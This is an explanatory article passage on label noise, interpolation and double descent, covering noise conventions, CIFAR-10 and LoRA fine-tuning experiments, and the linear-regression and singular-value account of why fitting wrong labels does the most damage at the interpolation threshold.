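# Label noise, double descent and the cost of fitting wrong labels

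## What are label noise, interpolation and double descent?

Label noise is error in the labels that a machine-learning model learns from. For example, a program that sorts photographs by what they show learns from examples labeled by people or software. Some of those labels are wrong because annotators make mistakes, pictures are ambiguous, or tools that gather images from the web pick up unrelated captions. Even standard research benchmarks contain such errors.

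Double descent is a pattern in which test error (the error on examples a model did not train on) falls, rises to a peak, and falls again as models get larger. The peak tends to occur when a model is just large enough to reproduce every label in its training set, and it is usually higher when more of those labels are wrong.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in K = 10 classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. If each of 900 dog photographs has a wrong label with probability ρ = 0.15, about 135 of them will be mislabeled. This probability is called the noise rate, and papers also write it as η, τ or δ. It does not determine which photographs are mislabeled or which wrong labels they get.

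### Kinds of label noise

Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly across the wrong classes. A dog gets each wrong label with probability ρ/(K − 1), here 0.15/9, so each of the nine wrong classes receives about 15 of the dogs. This is the usual baseline in experiments because it is described by a single number and is easy to add to a clean dataset. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) drew the wrong labels once, before training. A dog labelled "ship" therefore keeps that label on every pass through the data, and a network can memorize it.

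Real annotators confuse dogs with cats far more often than with ships. Class-conditional noise, which many papers call asymmetric, allows for this by making the label probabilities depend on the true class. A K × K table, the transition matrix T, lists these probabilities. Entry T_ij is the probability that an example of class i ends up with the label j, so each row sums to 1. The row for dogs might hold 0.85 under dog, 0.12 under cat, 0.03 under horse and zeros elsewhere. With 900 dogs, that gives 108 labeled as cats and 27 as horses. Experimenters often write such tables by hand. For example, *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) uses look-alike pairs such as cat to dog, deer to horse and bird to airplane. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) instead bases the pattern on a reference network's mistakes.

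The matrix still gives all 900 dogs the same chance of being mislabeled. Under instance-dependent noise, that chance varies from picture to picture within a class. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, lower the contrast of one CIFAR-10 dog until the fur, snout and ears fade and only a silhouette is left, which looks like a black cat. They label such pictures by the votes of a pool of classifiers, and they know what made each picture hard because they degraded it themselves. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, draw a separate flip probability for every image from a distribution centered on the noise rate they want, then use a trained model's probabilities for the other classes to choose the wrong label. Instance-dependent noise is closer to human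 error and harder to model. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), most algorithms at the time handled only noise that does not depend on the individual example.

These definitions all assume that the correct label is one of the K classes. If an animal dataset contains a photograph of the golfer Tiger Woods labeled "tiger", none of the classes is correct. Researchers call this open-set noise and usually treat it separately.

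Some tasks have numbers as targets instead of classes. If a model has to estimate a dog's age from its photograph, an owner who misremembers by a few months shifts the target a little. The standard description is additive:

Y = h(X) + ε

Here h(X) is the true age, Y is the recorded age, and ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². Nearly every target is slightly wrong, and σ² is the average squared error.

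### When a random label turns out to be right

The phrase "random label" is ambiguous. When corrupting a label, some experimenters pick the replacement from the K − 1 wrong classes. Others pick from all K, so on average one replacement in K is the correct label. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the first convention symm-exc and the second symm-inc. Nakkiran and colleagues exclude the true label, as does *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, while *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* includes it.

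When the draw includes the true label (symm-inc), a nominal noise rate of ρ yields a true rate of only ρ(1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) sets out this conversion. With ten classes, a nominal 15% means a true rate of 13.5%. With 100 classes the two rates are nearly equal, and with two classes the true rate is half the nominal one. The difference matters most in experiments with very noisy data. On CIFAR-10, a nominal 80% leaves 28% of the labels correct under symm-inc but 20% under symm-exc, which excludes the true label from the draw, so two papers that both report "80% symmetric noise" may be describing tests of rather different difficulty.

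Some papers don't make clear which convention they followed. Ma and colleagues describe a draw from all classes "including the ground truth label", but they give a probability of ρ/(K − 1) for every class. At ρ = 0.15, ten entries of that size add up to 0.167, but a row of the transition matrix has to add up to 1. Any formula in which ρ is the probability of a wrong label, like the one for test error below, requires the true rate.

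### Interpolation and its threshold

A model interpolates when it fits every label in its training set exactly, including the wrong ones. An interpolating network therefore classifies the 135 mislabeled dog photographs as "cat" or "ship". Its training error is zero, although 15% of its predictions on the 900 dog photographs are false. Large networks can interpolate even when every label is random.

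A straight line has two parameters and can pass through any two points at different horizontal positions, but fitting a third point usually takes a third parameter. Similarly, ordinary linear regression with d parameters can generally fit arbitrary targets for n training examples exactly once d reaches n. This is the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model and its training procedure can only just fit the whole training set.

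*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the same threshold in terms of the parameter settings that reach zero training error. Below the threshold, there are none. At the threshold they first appear, in a marginal, low-dimensional set, and above it this set typically becomes high-dimensional. There is therefore very little freedom at the threshold in how to fit the data, including its noise.

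For neural networks, the interpolation threshold has to be measured, because counting parameters is a poor way to find it. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) freezes most of a pretrained image network and trains a final layer together with a LoRA adapter, a small add-on whose rank determines its size. The training data are 5,000 images with 20% symmetric noise. The final layer alone has more trainable parameters than there are images, so a parameter count would place every model in the series past the threshold. Yet test loss was lowest at rank 1 and rose to a peak at rank 64.

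Nakkiran and colleagues built that measurement into a definition. Let 𝒯 be a training procedure, meaning the network together with the optimizer, the number of passes through the data, and any extras such as random cropping of the images. Its effective model complexity is the largest number of training examples that it can fit with almost no error:

EMC(𝒯) = max { n : average training error of 𝒯 on n examples ≤ ε }

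The average is over random training sets of size n, and ε is a small tolerance, set at 0.1. The interpolation threshold is the point where the effective model complexity equals the number of training examples in use.

Effective complexity depends on the labels and on how the network is trained, unlike a parameter count. Wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones, so a higher ρ lowers the effective complexity of a given network, and it takes a larger network to reach the threshold. Longer training raises effective complexity, so a single network can cross the threshold partway through training.

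### Bias, variance and the second descent

The textbook account of why test error depends on model size starts from the age-guessing task. Imagine collecting many different training sets of n dogs, training a model h_n on each, and asking all of these models about the same new dog x. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, write the average squared error as

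E[(Y − h_n(x))²] = (h(x) − E[h_n(x)])² + E[(h_n(x) − E[h_n(x)])²] + σ²

The term (h(x) − E[h_n(x)])² is the squared bias, the squared distance between the truth and the average prediction. The next term is the variance, which measures how far individual predictions scatter around their average. The final term, σ², is the noise in the new dog's recorded age, which no model can remove.

Suppose the dog is 4 years old, half of the training sets produce a model that guesses 4, and the other half produce one that guesses 6. The average guess is 5, so the squared bias is 1. Each guess is 1 away from the average, so the variance is also 1. If σ² = 1, the expected squared error is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

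Noise enters this sum twice. The visible σ² comes from the test target. The errors in the training targets also push each h_n around, and so they add to the variance. That hidden contribution depends on the model, and it is the part that matters for double descent. (Counting misclassified pictures does not split up as neatly as squared error does, but people use "bias" and "variance" in the same sense there.)

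In the classical account, a larger model has less bias because it can express more, and more variance because it fits the peculiarities of its training set more closely. Test error therefore follows a U-shaped curve as model size grows. This account wrongly assumes that variance keeps rising. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes double descent largely to the variance term, which can grow very large near the interpolation threshold and shrink again beyond it, provided that training finds a benign solution among the many that fit the data. The decomposition of error into bias and variance still holds. Larger models are not always better, since the curve also depends on the signal, the features, the optimizer and the regularization.

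Researchers had seen the peak in simple models by 1989, and *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* cites plots of it from 1990s statistical mechanics. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named double descent in 2018 and demonstrated it in decision trees, random-feature models and two-layer neural networks.

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed plotting test error against effective model complexity rather than model size. On their hypothesis, any change that raises effective complexity lowers test error when that complexity is well below or well above n. When the two are about equal, in the critical region, the same change may help or hurt. The peak in test error can therefore appear during the training of a network of fixed size, and adding data can move a model into the critical region by raising n. They acknowledge that the hypothesis is informal. They have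 no principled way to choose ε and no exact meaning for "well below", and they do not fully understand what sets the width of the critical region.

### Clean and noisy test error

Test labels may be just as noisy as training labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, show eight images from a web-scraped chihuahua collection, four of which are muffins. A classifier that correctly identifies the four dogs and rejects the muffins scores 50% against the recorded labels and 100% against the true ones.

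Under symmetric noise, a simple formula connects the two scores. Let e be the clean test error, the error against correct labels. With probability 1 − e the classifier is right about a picture, and the recorded label contradicts it only when that label is wrong, which has probability ρ. With probability e the classifier is wrong: it takes a dog for a cat, say. The recorded label contradicts this answer too, unless the noise happened to turn the same dog into a cat, which has probability ρ/(K − 1). Adding the cases gives

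noisy test error = (1 − e)ρ + e(1 − ρ/(K − 1)) = ρ + e(1 − ρK/(K − 1))

With K = 10, ρ = 0.15 and e = 0.10, the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right, but wrong labels make 135 of those look like mistakes. It gets the other 100 wrong, and the recorded label happens to match its wrong answer in fewer than two of them. The total is about 233 apparent mistakes, a noisy test error of 0.233.

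The derivation requires label noise that is independent of the classifier's predictions. This is true of fresh symmetric noise on test images but not of noise in the training labels, because an interpolating network predicts the wrong training labels by definition.

For fixed ρ and K, noisy error is a linear function of clean error. With ρ = 0.15 and K = 10, the intercept is 0.15 and the slope is 0.833. The slope is positive as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K, or 0.9 for ten classes, so noisy error rises whenever clean error does, and both reach their peaks and minimums at the same model sizes. If clean error rises six points at the threshold, from 0.10 to 0.16, noisy error rises five, from 0.233 to 0.283. A perfect classifier would still have a noisy error of 0.15. This matters for reading *Deep Double Descent*, whose opening plot measures error against noisy labels, at 15% noise on CIFAR-10,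 while the later plots use clean labels.

Toner and Storkey checked the relation on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 36% symmetric noise. They plotted a network's noisy accuracy against its clean accuracy after every pass through the data, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

Under other kinds of noise, noisy error is no longer a linear function of clean error. In the earlier class-conditional example, 12% of dogs are labelled "cat" and 3% "horse". A classifier that mistakes one dog in ten for a cat has the same clean error on dogs as one that mistakes one in ten for a ship, but its noisy error is 0.223 rather than 0.235. For the same clean error, a classifier has a lower noisy error when its mistakes resemble the annotators' mistakes.

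Toner and Storkey prove that only symmetric noise below the (K − 1)/K limit guarantees, for every dataset and set of candidate models, that the model with the lowest noisy error also has the lowest clean error. In one test they flipped 42% of labels between particular pairs of classes and chose the depth of a decision tree by its noisy accuracy. The chosen tree's clean accuracy was 18% below the best available. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, its noisy and clean accuracies peaked at almost the same point in training. Their theory did not predict this, and they describe the theory as incomplete.

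## How does the error peak change as labels get noisier?

As the noise rate rises, the peak gets higher and moves toward larger models. The original evidence comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who trained ResNet18s, a standard 18-layer design for images, on CIFAR-10 with 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20% symmetric label noise. At each noise level, the networks differed only in width, set by a number k that determines how many filters each layer has. The ordinary ResNet18 has k = 64. Every network trained for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data) with the Adam optimizer at a constant learning rate of 0.0001.

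### From a plateau to a peak

With no added noise, test error fell, levelled off around the interpolation threshold, and then fell again. Adding noise turned this plateau into a peak. The test labels were clean, so the peak must come from the wrong labels in the training set.

The peak also moved to larger models, because noisy labels are harder to fit and a network must be wider to reach the interpolation threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same shift when they added training images or used random cropping and flipping, which also make the training set harder to fit.

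Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, repeated the experiment with two other designs, a network with one hidden layer trained on 4,000 MNIST digits and a convolutional network trained on all of CIFAR-10. They also kept the test labels clean, and on both datasets more noise gave a higher peak. On MNIST a very small peak remained with no added noise, which they attribute to mistakes already present in the original labels. (Whether a peak requires noise is disputed, as discussed later.) Contrary to the general pattern, among MNIST networks too small to interpolate, those trained on noisy labels had lower test error than those trained on clean ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports double descent at several noise rates in a different task, arithmetic with remainders.

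Noise has an even clearer effect on the peak during a single network's training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when they trained a large ResNet18 with 20% label noise, its test error fell, rose and fell again. The error of a medium-sized one, which could barely fit the data by the end of training, fell and then rose, while a small one's error kept falling. Their summary of experiments lists no peak over training time in any of the zero-noise settings they checked, including several that had a peak over model size. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) likewise found that the peak during training disappeared without label noise.

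### A hump in the variance

A plateau in a curve that otherwise slopes down suggests that something was already pushing error up near the threshold, and that noise only made the effect large enough to see. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* by measuring bias and variance separately.

They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into two halves, trained a ResNet34 on each, and compared the two networks' predictions on the same test images. If f₁ and f₂ are the predicted class probabilities for a test image, the estimate of the variance is

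½ ‖f₁ − f₂‖²

averaged over test images. They repeated this for three random splits, which took six networks at every width. Subtracting the variance from the total squared error then gave the squared bias.

As the networks got wider, bias fell steadily, while variance rose and then fell. This pattern appeared without added label noise, across all the architectures and datasets tested. In the main experiment, the peak in variance was small compared with the bias, so total error still decreased with each increase in width. Adding label noise raised the variance enough that total error also peaked.

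In a hypothetical example, widening a network lowers its squared bias by 0.05 and raises its variance by 0.02. Error falls by 0.03, so the increase in variance isn't visible in the total. If label noise makes the same step raise variance by 0.08, error rises by 0.03 and the error curve has a peak. Noise can therefore produce a peak without changing the shape of the bias or variance curve.

This is good evidence about which component grows, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The two networks in each pair saw different images as well as different wrong labels, and both differences contribute to the measured variance. The noise rates also need a small correction before comparison with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. Yang and colleagues drew replacement labels from all ten classes, including the correct one, so a nominal 20% means 18% wrong labels.

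Averaging networks offers another check because it reduces variance and mostly leaves bias unchanged. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five ResNets at each width, each with its own draw of 15% label noise, and combined their predictions by vote, which helped most near the threshold. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, averaged small convolutional networks trained with a nominal 20% noise. Between widths 8 and 10, the error of single networks rose toward its peak, but the error of an average over 32 or more networks fell.

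They also replaced every training label with a random one. A network trained on such labels has an error rate near 90% at any width, so the error rate cannot show a peak. Their other measure, cross-entropy loss, still peaked. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label, averaged over test examples and measured in nats. Giving all ten classes equal probability gives a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 nats. At width 14, single networks averaged 8.66 nats because they were confident about labels that nobody could have predicted.

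The peak in error rate must therefore shrink again as ρ increases and the labels approach pure chance, even while the peak in loss remains large. The CIFAR-10 sweeps only go up to 20% noise, where the error peak is still growing.

### Noise sweeps on a pretrained network

All of these networks started from random weights. Most practitioners now fine-tune a pretrained model instead, and *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* tests whether the peak still appears in that setting. The main experiment fine-tunes DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images for 40 epochs. It varies the LoRA adapter's rank instead of network width. Test labels are clean, and the results are averages over five runs, or three for rank 768.

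| Rank | Noisy training labels fitted | Test loss, 20% noise | Test error, 20% noise | Test loss, no added noise | Test error, no added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 1.571 | 39.6% | 1.186 | 33.6% |
| 8 | 88.7% | 1.743 | 42.9% | 1.273 | 34.4% |
| 24 | 99.9% | 2.001 | 46.3% | 1.410 | 34.9% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.102 | 46.1% | 1.502 | 35.0% |
| 192 | 100% | 2.069 | 44.6% | 1.519 | 34.3% |
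| 768 | 100% | 1.953 | 42.5% | not run | not run |

With 20% label noise, loss rose by 0.53 nats as the adapter's rank increased from 1 to 64. The geometric mean of the probability the network gave the correct class fell from 0.21 to 0.12. Most of the rise in loss came as the adapter became able to fit the wrong labels.

Without added label noise, the error rate varied by less than two percentage points, but the loss rose by 0.33 nats and had no peak within the range tested. About half of that rise came from overconfidence, which rescaling the network's outputs removed. With noisy labels, the same rescaling left 83% of the rise in loss, so the noise was making the predictions worse, not just more confident.

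The second descent recovers less here than in the textbook picture, where the largest models often beat the best small one. At its peak, loss was 0.53 nats higher than at rank 1. By rank 192, where the adapter can already express any change to the weight matrices it modifies, loss had fallen only 0.03 nats from the peak. By rank 768, where the extra parameters are redundant, it had fallen 0.15 nats, which still left it 0.38 nats worse than at rank 1. Someone who followed the textbook picture and kept increasing the rank past the peak would have ended up with a much larger adapter and a worse result than at rank 1.

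ResNet-18s trained from scratch on the same images, with the same wrong labels, finished 0.66 nats below their best pre-peak loss, so the small noisy dataset was not the cause. A vision transformer trained from scratch recovered only 17% of its rise in loss, so architecture matters. The choice of pretrained model matters too. The larger DeiT-Small did finish below its rank-1 loss, at rank 768, and so did Qwen2.5-7B, a language model fine-tuned to sort news articles. Swin-Tiny, another vision transformer, had no peak because its loss rose steadily from rank 1.

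A simplified linear model suggests why pretraining can hold back the second descent. Let the pretrained weights miss the true weights by a vector δ, so that leaving them alone costs ‖δ‖² in excess error (error beyond the unavoidable noise). Fine-tune all d parameters on n examples with noise variance σ², where d > n + 1, and choose the smallest change that fits the data. The expected excess error becomes

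‖δ‖²(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n − 1)

Fine-tuning removes a fraction n/d of the starting error ‖δ‖² and adds a penalty for the noise it fits. It reduces the total error only if ‖δ‖² > σ²d/(d − n − 1). With d = 2,000, n = 200 and σ² = 1, the starting error has to exceed 1.11. A well-pretrained model starts below that threshold, so interpolating noisy data increases its error. Real adapters are not linear regressions, but the linear regression model reproduces the shape of the DeiT-Tiny curve, and it gives ordinary double descent when the starting error is large enough.

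The same study tested noise rates of 10, 20, 40 and 60%. Rank 1 was the best choice at every rate, and the rise from rank 1 to the peak grew as noise increased. Real annotator mistakes had a similar effect. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 relabeled by people, with about 40% of labels wrong, the rise was 0.66 nats. Synthetic noise produced a rise of 0.53 nats at half that noise rate, so the comparison doesn't show that human errors are worse than random ones.

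### Do the test labels have to be noisy too?

Dubost, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing*, claim that a peak appears during training only if both the training and test labels contain errors. They trained a small network to tell airplanes from ships using 300 CIFAR-10 images and tested it on 300 others. To make a noisy set, they swapped 30 airplane pictures for ship pictures without changing the labels, which they count as 10% noise. With noise in both sets, the test curve rose and fell again. With noise only in the training set, it sometimes levelled off but did not peak.

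For misclassification, the formula from the previous section rules this out as a general claim. With K = 2 and ρ = 0.1 it becomes

noisy test error = 0.1 + 0.8e

where e is the clean test error. If e never rises during training, neither does the noisy error, apart from chance variation in a small test set. If e has a five-point peak, the noisy error has a four-point one. Symmetric test noise can only flatten a peak that is already there. (If the swaps put wrong labels on just one class, the numbers change, but noisy error still cannot rise unless the classifier gets worse on at least one class.) Nakkiran and colleagues also supply direct counterexamples, since their peaks during training appear in error against clean labels.

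But Dubost and colleagues did not plot misclassification. What they call generalization error is cross-entropy loss, and the formula doesn't apply to it. Suppose the network gives probability p to the correct one of two classes. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ρ, so the expected loss against noisy labels is

−(1 − ρ) ln p − ρ ln(1 − p) = −ln p + ρ ln(p/(1 − p))

The first term on the right is the clean loss. The second grows as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer, because each wrong test label then adds more to the loss. Noisy test labels can therefore make the loss rise while the network improves. For example, if ρ = 0.1 and p rises from 0.9 to 0.999 during training, the clean loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001, while the noisy loss more than doubles, from 0.33 to 0.69.

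This may account for the upward part of Dubost and colleagues' curve. The later fall needs a further explanation, such as the network becoming less confident again, which they did not measure. The DeiT-Tiny results show that loss can peak as model size varies even when the test labels are clean. This leaves an observation about loss curves in one very small experiment. Dubost and colleagues also report a peak in six of nine epilepsy patients whose seizures they tried to forecast from brain recordings, but those recordings have no clean labels to compare against.

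Their results on learning rates are more useful. The peak appeared at low learning rates and vanished at higher ones. In one case it came back when they measured the loss more often, so some missing peaks may have fallen between measurements.

### Training length, dataset size and early stopping

OpenAI describes double descent as occurring "when not using early stopping or regularization". Early stopping means ending training when error on held-out examples is lowest, and most of the peaks above appear only without it. Nakkiran and colleagues say that many of their effects often disappear with the best stopping time, because training then ends before the network fits the wrong labels. They observed one exception, on CIFAR-100 without added noise. Regularization doesn't always prevent the peak. In the main setup of Yang and colleagues, noise produced a peak even with weight decay, a penalty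 on large weights.

Early stopping, tuned together with learning rate and weight decay, cut the rise in loss from 0.53 to 0.16 nats in the DeiT-Tiny experiments. All three settings were chosen separately for each rank, using 1,000 held-out images with clean labels. Training stopped on average at epoch 12 for rank 1 and epoch 3 for rank 384, and no selected network had reached 99% accuracy on its training labels.

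Long training matters only because it lets a network interpolate. The ResNet18s started from random weights and trained for 4,000 epochs, while the pretrained DeiT-Tiny needed 40 to interpolate. At 20 epochs, DeiT-Tiny's loss rose with rank because the lower ranks had not yet fitted the data. By 80 epochs, the peak had moved from rank 64 down to rank 32. Longer training also raised the loss at high ranks. At rank 64, it went from 2.10 after 40 epochs to 2.68 after 160.

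Results on how dataset size affects the peak are mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues found the peak in CIFAR-10 sweeps that used all 50,000 training images, so it is not limited to tiny datasets. In Dubost and colleagues' experiments, the peak disappeared when they went from 300 images to 3,000 at the same noise rate, possibly because their network could no longer fit them all. For DeiT-Tiny, the rise in loss from rank 1 to rank 64 grew from 0.41 nats at 2,500 images to 0.74 at 10,000, although each figure rests on two runs. Nearly all of that growth came from lower loss at rank 1, since four times as much noisy data hardly lowered the loss at rank 64.

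## Why does label noise do most damage at the interpolation threshold?

A model at the interpolation threshold has almost no freedom in how it fits its labels, so fitting even a small label error can require a large change in the weights, which makes predictions on new examples worse. In linear regression, this effect can be calculated exactly because the solution has a formula.

Suppose a model estimates a dog's age as a weighted sum of two measurements, the greyness of its muzzle and the cloudiness of its eyes, and the true weights are 2 and 2. The training set contains two dogs, with measurements (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), so their true ages are 4 and 4.2 years. With two parameters and two examples, the model is at its interpolation threshold. If the second owner reports 4.3 years instead of 4.2, the only weights that fit both ages are 1 and 3, so an error of 0.1 years moves each weight by 1.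 For a new dog with measurements (2, 0), the model then predicts an age of 2 years instead of the correct 4.

Because the two dogs are almost identical, the model has to fit the extra tenth of a year using a difference of only 0.1 in one measurement. More data would help. With a third dog that has measurements (1, 0) and a correctly recorded age of 2, the model can't fit all three ages, and the best compromise has weights of about 2.00 and 2.05.

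More parameters would also help. In the example with two dogs, we could add a third measurement, unrelated to age, that equals 1 for the first dog and −1 for the second. Many sets of weights would then fit both ages exactly, and the smallest set is about 1.97, 2.07 and −0.05. This model still reproduces the wrong age, but small changes in the weights are enough to fit it because the new measurement clearly separates the two dogs.

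### Dividing by the singular values

For n examples and d features, let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per example. The recorded targets are y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true weights and ε the errors. The singular value decomposition writes X as a sum of simple pieces:

X = Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each v_i is a direction in feature space, meaning a particular combination of the features, and u_i is the matching pattern across the training examples. All of these vectors have length 1. The singular value s_i measures how much the training inputs vary along v_i. The fitted weights are

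β̂ = Σ (u_i·y / s_i) v_i = Σ (v_i·β + u_i·ε / s_i) v_i

where the sum runs over the nonzero singular values. This covers ordinary least squares when d is at most n, and the minimum-norm interpolator (of all the weight vectors that fit the data exactly, the shortest) when d is larger. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights ends at the same solution, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues show in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019).

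Along each direction, the fit recovers the true weight plus the label error divided by the singular value s_i. The original two-dog table has singular values of 2.05 and 0.049. The second is small because the training dogs barely differ in its direction, in which one measurement goes up and the other goes down. The 0.1-year error has a component of about 0.07 along each of the two patterns. Dividing this by 2.05 gives a weight error of 0.035, and dividing it by 0.049 gives 1.41.

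Independent label errors with variance σ² add, on average, σ²/s_i² to the squared error of the weights along v_i, where s_i is the corresponding singular value. Making the singular value ten times smaller therefore makes this added error a hundred times larger.

*Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric reason why the smallest singular values approach zero when d is close to n. If training examples are added one at a time, the first varies along a single direction. The second partly overlaps with the first, so only the remainder adds information about a new direction. A larger share of each later example lies along directions already covered. When n reaches d, a single example has to supply all the variation in the last remaining dimension, and it is unlikely to supply much. Further examples then add variation in the weak directions. For independent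 features with variance 1, random-matrix theory puts the smallest nonzero singular value near |√n − √d| in large samples.

### The size of the peak

Hastie and colleagues also give the total cost. Let n and d grow together with a fixed ratio γ = d/n, and let r² be the squared length of β, which measures the strength of the signal. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the excess error approaches

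σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

The fine-tuning formula in the previous section is the finite-sample version of the second line, with ‖δ‖² in place of r². The table sets r² = 1.

| γ = d/n | Smallest singular value when n = 200 | Excess error, σ² = 0 | Added by noise, σ² = 0.25 | Excess error, σ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
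| 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 30.6 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

A model that ignores the data and always predicts zero has an excess error of 1. The fitted model does worse than this at γ = 0.9 and γ = 1.1, and at γ = 1 the formula gives an infinite error.

Without label noise, the test error has no peak. It is zero up to the threshold and then climbs steadily, because n examples span only n of the d directions and the minimum-norm solution puts no weight on the rest.

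The noise term is proportional to σ² at every model size, but the multiplier is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9, 10 at γ = 1.1 and 1 again at γ = 2. The same increase in noise therefore adds about ten times as much error near the threshold as at half or twice the threshold size. This matches how the peak grew with ρ in the image experiments. It doesn't explain why the peak also moved to larger networks, because in linear regression the threshold stays at d = n however noisy the targets are.

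Beyond the threshold, the noise term shrinks because the minimum-norm solution can spread the fit over more features, so the fit requires a shorter weight vector. The true weights have a squared length of 1. With σ² = 0.25, the average squared length of the fitted weights is 3.25 at γ = 0.9 and 3.41 at γ = 1.1, but only 0.75 at γ = 2.

The formula is less successful as a model of the whole double descent curve. It has no first descent, because the regression always includes every relevant feature and so has no bias below the threshold. In this example, its second descent ends at γ = 2, the error then rises toward 1, and the lowest errors are below the threshold. Hastie and colleagues get curves closer to those of neural networks by leaving out some relevant features or by concentrating the signal in a few strong directions. Later sections cover both cases.

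### Three conditions for a peak

The prediction for a new input x is x·β̂, so the noise changes it by

Σ (x·v_i)(u_i·ε) / s_i

Schaeffer and colleagues derive three conditions from this sum. The training inputs must have small but nonzero singular values, the new input must vary along the corresponding directions, and the best linear model must leave some error in the training targets along those directions.

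They tested this on three real datasets (California house prices, diabetes progression and life expectancy by country) and on one synthetic dataset. Since the number of features in a dataset is fixed, they varied n instead of d. Test error spiked at n = d in all four. They then removed the conditions one at a time:

- To remove small singular values, they set every singular value below a cutoff to zero, so that the regression ignored those directions.
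- To stop the test inputs from varying along the weak directions, they projected them onto the leading ones.
- To remove unmatchable targets, they fitted a linear model to the entire dataset and replaced every target with that model's prediction.

Each change prevented the peak in the 2023 paper. *Double Descent Demystified*, the later web version in ICLR Blogposts, describes the first two changes more cautiously, as diminishing or removing the peak.

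The same is true in the two-dog example. The model still predicts the right age for a new dog with measurements (1, 1), because those measurements have no component along the weak direction. If both owners report the correct age, the model recovers the weights 2 and 2 exactly, however similar the dogs are.

The third test doesn't isolate label noise. Replacing the targets removes random errors, but it also removes any real pattern that a linear model can't express, and such a pattern can have the same effect as noise.

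The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. If both owners overstate the age by 0.1 years, the fitted weights are 2.1 and 2, but if one overstates it and the other understates it by the same amount, the weights can become 4.1 and 0. Schaeffer and colleagues used this to build training sets that raised test error by a factor of 10 to 1,000 without changing the training error.

In practice, the first condition is the easiest to remove. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty c on the squared length of the weights, replaces the factor 1/s with s/(s² + c). With c = 0.01, the factor for the weak direction in the two-dog example drops from 20.5 to 3.9, and the factor for the strong direction hardly changes. Hastie and colleagues found that ridge regression with the best penalty beats the unpenalized solution at every γ. When the model omits some relevant features, well-tuned ridge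 regression even does best near γ = 1, where the unpenalized solution does worst. The threshold is therefore harmful only when the model fits the training labels exactly.

Early stopping works in a similar way. Each step of gradient descent closes a fraction ηs_i² of the remaining gap along v_i, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.2, the two-dog model learns its strong direction in a few steps. After 100 steps it has covered only 5% of the distance along the weak one, and covering 90% takes about 4,800 steps. Stopping early therefore keeps most of the signal and little of the magnified noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping may partly explain why studies of how language models improve with size generally show no peak.

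### From linear regression to neural networks

Unlike linear regression, which uses fixed features, a neural network learns its features. Hastie and colleagues point out that the correspondence they draw between linear regression and neural networks holds only when training barely changes the network's weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns against assuming that deep networks behave like very large linear models.

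In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) study a small network that learns features. It has one hidden layer, which squares its inputs, and it learns from the noisy outputs of another network of the same kind. As they increased the number of training examples, test error peaked when the noise was large but not when it was small, and stronger regularization reduced the peak. Their equations matched simulated training almost exactly, although the derivation relies on unproved simplifications. They could not determine exactly how much noise produces a peak.

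Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022) give a more general argument in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. If an eigenvalue is close to zero, the parameters can move a long way in the corresponding direction with almost no effect on the training loss. For linear regression, with half the average squared error as the loss, the eigenvalues are s_i²/n, so the small ones correspond to the small singular values above.

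They estimate how much the network's loss on a new example would fall if that example joined the training set. Averaging over new examples gives a lower bound on the test loss:

test loss ≥ L₀ + C / ((n + 1)λ_min)

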